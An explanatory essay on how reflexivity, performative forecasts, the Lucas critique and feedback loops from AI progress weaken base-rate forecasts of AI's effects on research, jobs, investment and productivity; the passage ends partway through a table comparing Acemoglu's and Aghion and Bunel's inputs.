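# Forecasting the effects of AI when AI changes the processes the forecast relies on

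## Base rates and what they take for granted

Most forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect research, economic growth and employment start from the past. An economist forecasting output growth looks at growth in earlier decades, and an analyst forecasting how many translators a country will employ starts from how many it employs now. Statisticians call these past figures base rates. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable cases, and the reference class is the set of those cases. Nearly all the base rates for research, growth and jobs date from before capable AI existed, and AI can change the processes behind them. Reflexivity is a general name for this situation, in which the thing being forecast, or the forecast itself, changes the process the forecast relies on.

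### From past cases to a forecast

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) includes a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to explain the method. About fifty years ago, he and some colleagues at the Hebrew University were writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. He asked everyone to write down privately when they would hand the finished book to the Ministry of Education, and the answers all fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. Although the expert had just guessed about two years himself, he recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken roughly seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average.

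Kahneman worked out the reasoning with the psychologist Amos Tversky in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which separates case data, meaning what one knows about the particular project, from base-rate data, meaning how similar projects turned out. People rely on case data even when they have little of it. A plan describes what happens if everything goes right, and each possible mishap (a strike, late materials, bad weather) looks unlikely by itself. But ten independent hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance, leave only about a 35% chance that none of them occurs. A forecaster who asks how long such projects usually take doesn't have to estimate each hazard, because the past cases already include the delays that hazards caused.

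Their procedure keeps the case data and gives it a limited weight. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive guess about the case in hand, judges how well guesses of this kind track outcomes, and then moves the guess towards the class average:

estimate = class average + ρ × (guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between guesses and outcomes, which runs from 0 for guesses with no predictive value to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. The editor also believes they would pick the better seller from any two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80% into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

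Choosing a reference class takes judgement. There is plenty of data on novels in general, but most of them are not much like the book in question. The same author's earlier books resemble it closely, but there are few of them. Kahneman later advised trying several classes and thinking harder if they disagree.

In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had evaluated the procedure systematically. Researchers have since done so, mostly on construction projects. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found that the method generally improved on conventional cost estimates, including for 420 building projects in Turkey. But Iceland's road authority, which already estimated its costs well, had little to gain, and a researcher who followed a multi-billion-kroner public project in Denmark saw no improvement.

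A base rate can also be a rate of change. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has been changing and assumes that pace will continue. This method is usually hard to beat. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. Some were experts in those fields and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 questions to resolve, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

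### The stability premise

Forecasters who use base rates assume, usually without writing it down, that the process that produced the past cases will also produce the next one. The experience of other curriculum teams was a guide for Kahneman's team because writing a textbook took the same sort of work each time.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has failed to happen in n tries, the chance that it happens on the next try is 1/(n + 2). After 70 years without success, the chance for the coming year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The formula uses nothing about the coming year except that it follows 70 failures. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a Cold Takes blog post, gives a more elaborate estimate of this kind for AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It starts from how long people have tried to build such a system, how many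 researchers and how much computing power they have used, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The central estimates are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Counting researchers and computing power is more careful than counting years, but anyone who uses the estimate still has to assume that the next unit of effort is the same sort of try as the earlier ones, which may not be true if AI does some of the work.

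Kahneman and Tversky used the term conditionality for the general problem that experts usually assume normal conditions when they make estimates. An expert who estimates a firm's future revenue, for example, will often say, if pressed, that "all bets are off" if those conditions change drastically. They counted this habit among the reasons people's ranges are too narrow. When people give a range that they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters do much better because the same patterns of signs recur and they learn how often each one brings rain or sun. Cantarelli and colleagues make a similar point about construction, where unforeseen developments during a project can make it a poor match for the cases the planner chose at the outset.

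Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller sets it from outside the model, and endogenous if other parts of the model determine it. Someone forecasting a wheat harvest can safely treat rainfall as exogenous, because the harvest doesn't affect the rain. In a forecast of AI progress, treating the speed of research as exogenous is harder to justify, because AI systems now do part of the research.

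A structural relation is one that stays the same when policy or technology changes. Many past correlations are not structural. A forecaster can use a falling barometer needle to predict a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. In economics, the best-known warning against assuming that past correlations will survive a change in policy is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Forecasters often hope that an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent, will be structural. At an elasticity of 0.4, ten percent more researchers yield about four percent more research.

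In a feedback loop, an output of a process becomes an input to the same process. In the simplest case, elasticities determine how much the loop matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% better AI makes research 0.5% faster, and that 1% faster research makes AI 0.4% better. The product of these elasticities is 0.2, so an outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25%. A forecaster who left out the loop would miss a fifth of the total effect. If the product of the elasticities is one or more, the total grows without limit.

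### Four ways AI can break the premise

AI can change the speed of a process. Suppose a laboratory has halved the computing power it needs for a given result every year, with people writing all the code. Once AI writes much of the code, the next halving may take eight months, and a forecaster who assumes the old pace will expect it too late. This is a feedback loop, because better AI speeds up the work that makes AI better.

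Job forecasts have a different weak point, the quantity the analyst uses as an anchor. An analyst might list the tasks that bookkeepers do, estimate what share of them AI could handle, and use that to work out how many bookkeepers firms will need. But the list describes the job at one point in time, and it can go out of date even without a feedback loop. If firms with AI have already moved their bookkeepers from entering invoices to checking them and advising clients, the analyst is estimating AI's effect on a job that few people still do.

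AI can also make experiments that measure its effects less reliable. To find out how much AI speeds up programmers, a researcher might allow it on a random half of their tasks and forbid it on the other half. This works only while programmers agree to do some tasks without AI. Once the keenest AI users refuse to take part, the trial measures the speed-up only among the remaining programmers.

Finally, people act on forecasts. If a widely read prediction of rapid AI progress persuades investors to pay for more data centres, the extra computing power can help bring that progress about. A forecast is performative if its publication changes the outcome it describes. Such a forecast can also defeat itself. For example, a prediction of shortages may prompt firms to build the capacity that prevents them.

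These problems need different fixes. A forecaster with an out-of-date task list may only need a newer one. If the keenest AI users avoid a trial, a larger sample will make its estimate more precise but no less biased. And where AI has changed the speed of its own development, even last month's speed may mislead, because AI is still changing it.

### Misses with more ordinary causes

Forecasts also go wrong in a stable world when the forecaster picks a poor reference class. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, mention California's high-speed railway. A planner who looks only within the state will find no earlier high-speed line, although dozens of similar projects elsewhere could have supplied costs and schedules. Railway building has not changed in this example, and choosing a better reference class corrects the error.

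Chance is the other ordinary cause. Kahneman and Tversky point out that firms with an exceptionally good year will, on average, do less well the next year, because some of the good year was luck. This regression towards the mean makes it hard to tell whether a sudden speed-up will last. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would continue. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) having often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. In August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September 2026.

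One missed forecast isn't enough to tell whether the cause was chance, a poorly chosen reference class, or a change in the underlying process, but a series of misses sometimes is. Misses due to chance fall on both sides of the forecast. If the reference class was poor but the process is stable, the misses tend to fall on the same side from the start. If the process changed, the misses begin around some date, and they grow if there is a feedback loop. In practice, the series is often too short to distinguish these patterns.

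### Whether to leave base rates behind

People who say that past cases no longer apply have often been wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 information-technology projects to rate, from one to ten, how unique their project was and therefore how hard to compare with others. Managers rated 59 projects seven or higher. The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found that someone in the same organisation or industry had already done something similar to each of the 59. One manager gave a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 places, because this was the first in the Czech Republic. Each extra point of perceived uniqueness was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. This correlation may arise because troubled projects feel more unusual to the people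 running them, but that would not change the finding that all 59 projects had precedents.

Expecting a break with the past has also misled forecasters about technology. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters predicted. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI belongs with earlier general technologies whose effects took decades to spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, so a forecaster cannot easily settle the matter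 by averaging the two.

The tournament also gives evidence of the limits of base rates. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute says the mechanical rules did so well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. The rules therefore did well largely where the stability premise held. The study of uniqueness has a similar limit. A bank that finds a precedent for its compliance software may still learn little about timing if people wrote the old version and AI will write most of the new one.

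Forecasters can check the claim that "this time is different" against data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a set success rate. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, but noted, based on only six data points, that progress since 2024 might be faster. Later models supported this, and *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the recent ones. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 at the old pace and about 116 at the new one.

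Other measures only partly agree. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that progress on most of its measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But a single straight line best fitted an index of results from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of task.

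A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected that a bent trend line has an extra parameter, so it will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one. The objection is correct, so predicting new data is a better test than fitting old data, and METR's early note passed that test. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a harder problem. Benchmarks depend partly on the models people test with them, so two measures that both sped up in 2024 may share a fault instead of confirming each other.

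Even a real bend in the trend does not show that feedback caused it. Epoch AI lists several changes that came within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power used when models answer. People could have introduced all of these without help from AI. Over a year or so, the cause may not matter much, and a forecaster who uses a recent rate of progress can do well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Over five or ten years, the cause matters much more, because the gains from a single improvement in training methods run out, while a feedback loop can keep raising the rate.

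## Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If people act on it, the past cases it was based on become a poorer guide, because nobody in those cases was reacting to the forecast.

The best-known example of a forecast that changes what people do is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton named in a 1948 essay. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. A self-defeating forecast prevents the outcome it predicts. For example, a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. The investor George Soros used the word reflexivity for a similar process in markets, in which investors' beliefs move prices and the prices then change the businesses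 that the beliefs are about.

A forecast can change what people do without anyone trying to game it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, from Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A family that buys books because a university's admissions model counts the books at home is gaming a measure. Drivers who choose a road because of a traffic forecast can change the traffic, but they are only trying to get home.

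### When a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described, and concluded that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the reply that came in 1954, which considered whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and still be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied this question for prices, and Herbert Simon studied it for elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind.

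At least one correct public forecast provably exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A drawing is enough to prove this. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the forecast equals the outcome. A line showing the outcome that each forecast produces runs from the left edge to the right edge. Because the line has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal. The forecast at that point, called a fixed point, still comes true after it is published.

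Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast that vacancies for junior programmers will fall by x percent next year. Some students read it and look for other kinds of work, so employers get fewer applicants and leave their advertisements up for longer. Suppose the actual fall is then 30 − 0.5x percent. A published forecast of 30% leads to a fall of only 15%, and a forecast of 10% leads to a fall of 25%. The only forecast that comes true is 20%, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. If vacancies would have fallen by 30% with no reaction to the forecast, an analyst who published 30% correctly predicted what would happen without a reaction, even though the forecast looks poor beside the actual fall of 15%.

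Now suppose the government reacts instead of the students. If the forecast is above 15%, the government pays firms to hire beginners, and vacancies fall by only 5%. Otherwise it does nothing, and vacancies fall by 25%. Every forecast up to 15% is then too low and every forecast above 15% is too high, so no public forecast can be correct. In the drawing, the line jumps over the diagonal without touching it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about social distancing and mentions that some people call the problem the prophet's dilemma.

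When people act on a forecast, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose lenders will pay for new data centres only if they read that computing power will grow by at least 40% next year. With their money it will grow by 60%, and without it by 10%. Then a forecast of 60% would come true, and so would a forecast of 10%. Data on past growth can't show which will come true, because that depends on which one the lenders believe.

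### Refitting a forecast to its own effects

The 1954 theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but an analyst who doesn't know how people will react still has to find it. The obvious method is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and publish the result as the next forecast. In the example with the students, a first forecast of 30% leads to a fall of 15%. Publishing 15% leads to 22.5%, publishing that leads to 18.75%, and the distance from 20% keeps halving. The method fails if people react strongly enough. If the actual fall were 50 − 1.5x, 20% would still be the only correct forecast, but an analyst who started at 22% would then see 17%, 24.5% and 13.25%, each further from 20% than the last.

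Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. One of their examples is a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes the applicant more likely to default. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, here a fixed pattern of applicants and defaults. Perdomo and colleagues let every model have its own. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model, and the performative risk is the model's average error on those data:

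PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a forecaster can reduce the error either by fitting the existing data better or by changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this one produces, so refitting it on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one numerical version, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. At θ = 0.25 both are 75%, so the model is stable and its forecast is correct. At θ = 1/3 the model is optimal,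 even though its forecast is about 83% and the true chance is only about 77%. Its average squared error is 0.183, slightly below the stable model's 0.188, because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and the result easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated refitting settles down. It converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / b

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit, and b measures how strongly a change in the data can change the slope of the error. Each round of refitting multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εb/γ. In the vacancies example, with squared error, γ and b are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. When the students react three times as strongly, ε is 1.5 and the condition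 fails. Under similar assumptions, the stable and optimal models are close together, so a forecaster who keeps refitting loses little accuracy.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory behind these results assumes the world responds to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used. That is a reasonable approximation for a bank that refits a credit model every month, but a poor one for annual forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, because by the third forecast the students will have seen the first two miss, and AI will have changed as well. There is also little evidence here about how strongly people react in practice. The experiment by Perdomo and colleagues started from real data, but they modelled the reaction themselves.

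### Valid forecasts and misleading scores

In the subsidy example, the jump in the reaction means that no single published number can be correct, but a forecaster can still be right on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can randomise can always make predictions that match the outcomes on average, even if the reaction jumps. Suppose the analyst faces the same situation many times and tosses a coin each time to choose between publishing 15% and 15.1%. Vacancies then fall by 25% half the time and by 5% half the time. The average fall is 15%, almost exactly the average forecast, although each forecast misses by about ten points.

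Perdomo's theorem covers checks on whether forecasts match outcomes, both on average and within many different groups of people. It also gives efficient methods for finding forecasts that pass these checks. In many cases, the methods need no more data or computing than ordinary prediction. If validity means passing such checks, then Morgenstern was wrong.

Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast useful, though. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass all of them while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and can even have the largest possible error. Suppose each of Merton's banks fails with exactly the probability that a trusted newspaper prints. If the newspaper prints 50% for every bank, about half of them fail and the forecasts look calibrated, but they don't help a depositor tell one bank from another. If it prints 0% for every bank, the forecasts are also calibrated,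 and every bank survives.

The same difficulty undermines the usual ways of scoring forecasters. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is proper as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. With the coin that reacts to its forecast, a forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should say 83%, even though 75% is the forecast that would come true. The expected score is the sum of two parts, the forecaster's error about the probability and the unpredictability of the event itself. A forecaster who can influence the event can reduce the second part by making the event more predictable.

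Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. The analyst can predict a 5% fall in vacancies if the government pays firms to hire beginners and a 25% fall if it doesn't, and this can be correct whatever the government decides. But the conditions have to cover every way the forecast affects the outcome, so conditioning on the subsidy isn't enough if students also react to the forecast.

Boeken and colleagues prove that even when the condition captures every route, standard scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts. For example, suppose vacancies will certainly fall by 5% with the subsidy but could fall by anything from 10% to 40% without it. An analyst whose pay depends on accuracy wants the government to pay the subsidy, because the result is then easy to predict. The analyst can make this more likely by exaggerating how far vacancies would fall without the subsidy. If the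 government then pays it, the exaggeration won't reduce the analyst's pay, because nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers have proposed two remedies. One combines a standard accuracy score with a score based on the payoff of the person who uses the forecast. The other estimates the distance between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes it brings about, leaving out the unpredictability of the event, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering towards an outcome that is easy to predict. Both are harder to use than the Brier score, and for a single event, such as the arrival of a particular AI capability, there is very little data to estimate that distance.

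### Expected progress and AI investment

The most important place to look for this kind of loop is AI investment, where investors who expect fast progress pay for computing power that helps bring it about. Because the loop depends on what people think AI will earn, it can start long before AI has raised economic output enough to pay for more computing power, and it can reverse while AI is still improving.

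*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion combined in 2026, including in data centres and chips. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more on these investments than their operations brought in. Some are borrowing or raising money from investors to cover the difference, and their lenders are betting on future revenue. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

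The Bank of England also warned that the loop could run in reverse, with these commitments coming under strain if people lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. But the Bank found that spillovers from recent market falls had so far been limited.

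Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that on 5 November the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. The sell-off is weak evidence that pessimism about AI can slow its progress by reducing investment, because investors had other reasons to sell. It came two days after American voters rejected data centres (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*), and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links it to those votes. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. Limits on building would slow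 the growth of computing power even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Higher interest rates had also already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money.

A week earlier, on 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies had lost more than $1 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to technology companies' heavy spending and partly to a poor outlook from the chipmaker Intel. Investors who sell because a company is spending too much may expect as much AI progress as before but be less confident that it will be profitable. The Bank of England reported repeated swings in expected AI earnings since July, while AI capabilities continued to grow.

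To complete the reverse loop, lower expectations would have to reduce spending on computing power, which would then have to slow AI progress. The largest companies have not cut back. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that they currently plan $500 billion more capital spending than in 2026. It also covers a poll in which macroeconomists considered a collapse in AI spending the likeliest cause of the next recession, and most commonly expected that recession to start in 2029 or later. These opinions about the future show that economists take the reverse loop seriously, but not that it has begun.

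The evidence for the forward loop also has a gap. Companies and lenders clearly invest because they expect AI to earn money, but it doesn't follow that published forecasts persuade them. Executives can see their own sales, order books and results from unreleased models, and good news there would raise both their forecasts and their spending. To measure a forecast's effect, a researcher would need to find a case in which the forecast changed but the underlying news did not, then trace the resulting investment through to new data centres. The fall in share prices after the November votes is not such a case, because the votes could affect construction directly.

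Until someone finds one, a forecaster can't put a number on how strongly expectations drive AI investment. Anyone who extrapolates past growth in computing power still assumes that lenders will stay as willing to lend as they were during that growth. If lenders behave as in the example with two correct forecasts, small changes in their confidence could make little difference for years, and then one more small change could stop construction.

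## Economic relations that hold only until conditions change

The last section covered forecasts that fail because people react to them. A forecast can also fail when people react to something else, such as a new tax or technology, because the forecaster's data describe how they behaved before the change. Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He was criticizing the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies.

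### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is a pattern in historical data in which unemployment tends to be low and output high when prices and wages rise fast. Many economists in the 1960s believed this meant a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation for good, and simulations with the main forecasting models supported this view.

Lucas explained the pattern with a simple model of sellers. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. If their price goes up, customers may want more of their product, which makes it worth producing more. Or all prices may be going up, in which case the seller gains nothing by working harder. The seller can't tell which it is, so they treat part of any surprise as good news. Adding up all the sellers gives

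output = normal output + θβ × (price level − price level people expected)

Here β is how strongly sellers respond to a rise they believe is specific to their market, and θ is the share of a surprise that they put down to their own market. Sellers learn θ from experience:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is how much prices vary between markets and σ² is how unpredictable the general price level is.

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for decades, so people expect 2%, and θβ is 0.5. In a year of 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year of no inflation it is 1% below. An economist who plots these years finds a steady line, on which output differs from normal by 0.5 × inflation − 1. According to that line, 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. It might do so for a year, but once people expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to normal. The line is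 then 0.5 × inflation − 3, because the constant subtracted is half the inflation people expect, which has risen from 2% to 6%.

The slope can change as well. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, θ is a half. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² triples, θ drops to a quarter and the same surprise changes output by half as much.

More data from the 2% years would not have helped the economist, because even a perfect estimate of the old relation describes the economy before the change. Lucas stressed that his complaint was not about poor estimates.

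These errors can be large, and they can make a policy look weaker than it is. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit on new equipment would raise investment, treating every credit as permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end will hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one could raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implied. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to shrink that figure somewhat.

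### Goodhart's law and unread forecasts

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something. The law overlaps with Lucas's argument, since a government that raises inflation to increase employment is using the Phillips curve in this way. But Goodhart's law requires somebody to use the measure as a target, and a performative forecast requires somebody to read it, whereas Lucas's sellers only watch prices.

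Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the American gold depository, so its records show no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies. If the government dismissed the guards, people would try to rob it, whether or not anyone had published a study of the records.

An economic relation estimated from past data can stop holding when technology changes. Suppose an economist finds, from twenty years of data, that firms cut clerical staff by 0.3% for every 1% fall in the price of software. During those years, software did a few steps of each clerk's work. If new software can do most of the job, firms could cut several times as many staff for the same fall in price. They could also cut fewer for a while, because firms that expect much better software next year may put off buying.

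### Modelling the parts that stay the same

Lucas's remedy was to model the things that policy doesn't change and work out people's behaviour from them. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) summarises these as tastes, technology and limits on resources. In the model of sellers, β depends on factors such as how easily sellers can store goods or shift work between days. A forecaster who knows β, the variation between markets and the new inflation policy can recalculate the line for 6% inflation instead of extending the old one.

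Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of policies that follow a stable and widely understood rule. He saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of the effects of one-off measures, because it is hard to know what people expect from a measure they have not seen before.

Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in wage equations when inflation began to behave differently, around the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the break-up of the Bretton Woods currency system in the late 1960s. According to Sergi's history of the debate, Keynesian economists replied to the critique that their models' parameters had stayed stable through the 1970s, and that supply shocks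 better explained that decade's high inflation and unemployment.

Central banks now use models that start from the decisions of households and firms, with parameters that are supposed to stay the same when policy changes. But in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado found that most of the parameters in such a model drifted.

AI also changes what machines can do. Lucas could treat technology as fixed because a central bank that changes inflation doesn't have this effect. He did consider technological change in a footnote, where he suggested that a random walk, a series of unpredictable and independent steps, probably describes its effects well. If AI helps people build better AI, the steps are no longer independent, and a forecaster has to model how technology improves. Economists have tried to do this with growth models that include the feedback.

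### Sudden shifts in averages

The econometrician David Hendry thinks forecasts fail for a different reason than the one given in the Lucas critique. His paper *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000) divides a forecast's error into eight parts, including poor estimates, a badly specified model, faulty recent data and bad luck. Most of these average out to zero or stay small. Large, repeated misses come from a shift in the long-run average that a variable returns to.

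Changes in how variables respond to one another, the kind Lucas had in mind, are much harder to detect. Hendry simulated a two-variable economy for 120 periods and, halfway through, reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients linking each period to the one before, leaving the averages unchanged. Even at their best, standard tests detected the break less than a quarter of the time.

After a shift in the average, a simple rule can forecast more accurately than a carefully built model. Suppose an industry's growth has averaged 2% a year, and half of any departure from the average carries over into the next year. Growth is at 2% when the average jumps to 5%. Leaving out random shocks, growth over the next three years is 3.5%, 4.25% and about 4.6%. A forecaster using the old model keeps expecting growth to fall back towards 2%, so each year's forecast is 1.5 points too low. Someone who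 predicts last year's growth is too low by 1.5 points, then 0.75, then about 0.4. Hendry reports that methods which cope with such breaks tend to win forecasting competitions, even when they include none of the variables that cause the outcome.

Professional forecasters already worked this way in the 1970s. Lucas noticed that they ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often and, after a run of forecasts that were too high, lowered the next one by the average error. This is adaptive forecasting, which gives recent observations more weight than old ones. Lucas agreed that it worked in the short term, but objected that a model needing constant adjustment can forecast the next quarter accurately and still be useless for predicting the effects of a policy the government has never tried.

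Lucas and Hendry therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Hendry's simulation supports Lucas on one point, since the hidden break reversed many of the economy's responses to a shock and would have misled anyone giving policy advice. A forecaster predicting next year's AI spending should probably follow Hendry and adjust quickly, but a ten-year forecast offers no chance to adjust along the way. If a feedback loop raises the average every year, a forecaster who predicts last year's figure will be too low every year.

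### Acemoglu's cautious forecast

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is the best-known cautious forecast of AI's economic effects. It estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

The estimate relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose an economy spends 5% of its income on bookkeeping, and a new tool cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%. The economy can now produce everything it produced before with 1% fewer resources, because 20% of 5% is 1%, so TFP rises by about 1%. In an economy with competitive markets, the same multiplication works for any small improvement, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how it spreads from one industry to another. For AI this becomes

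TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying the share of the economy AI affects by the average cost saving in the affected tasks. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could do or speed up, account for about 20% of GDP. Using AI would be profitable in 23% of those, so it affects 4.6% of the economy. In experiments with customer-service staff and with professionals writing documents, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

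The first draft used a labour share of 57% and estimated a TFP gain of 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stressed that this was the gain for a whole decade and suggested that 0.71 points a year would have been plausible. Acemoglu's preferred figure is lower because AI may save less on harder tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives it as roughly 0.05% a year, with GDP 1.1% to 1.6% higher after ten years. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more.

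### Other inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got about ten times the gain.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
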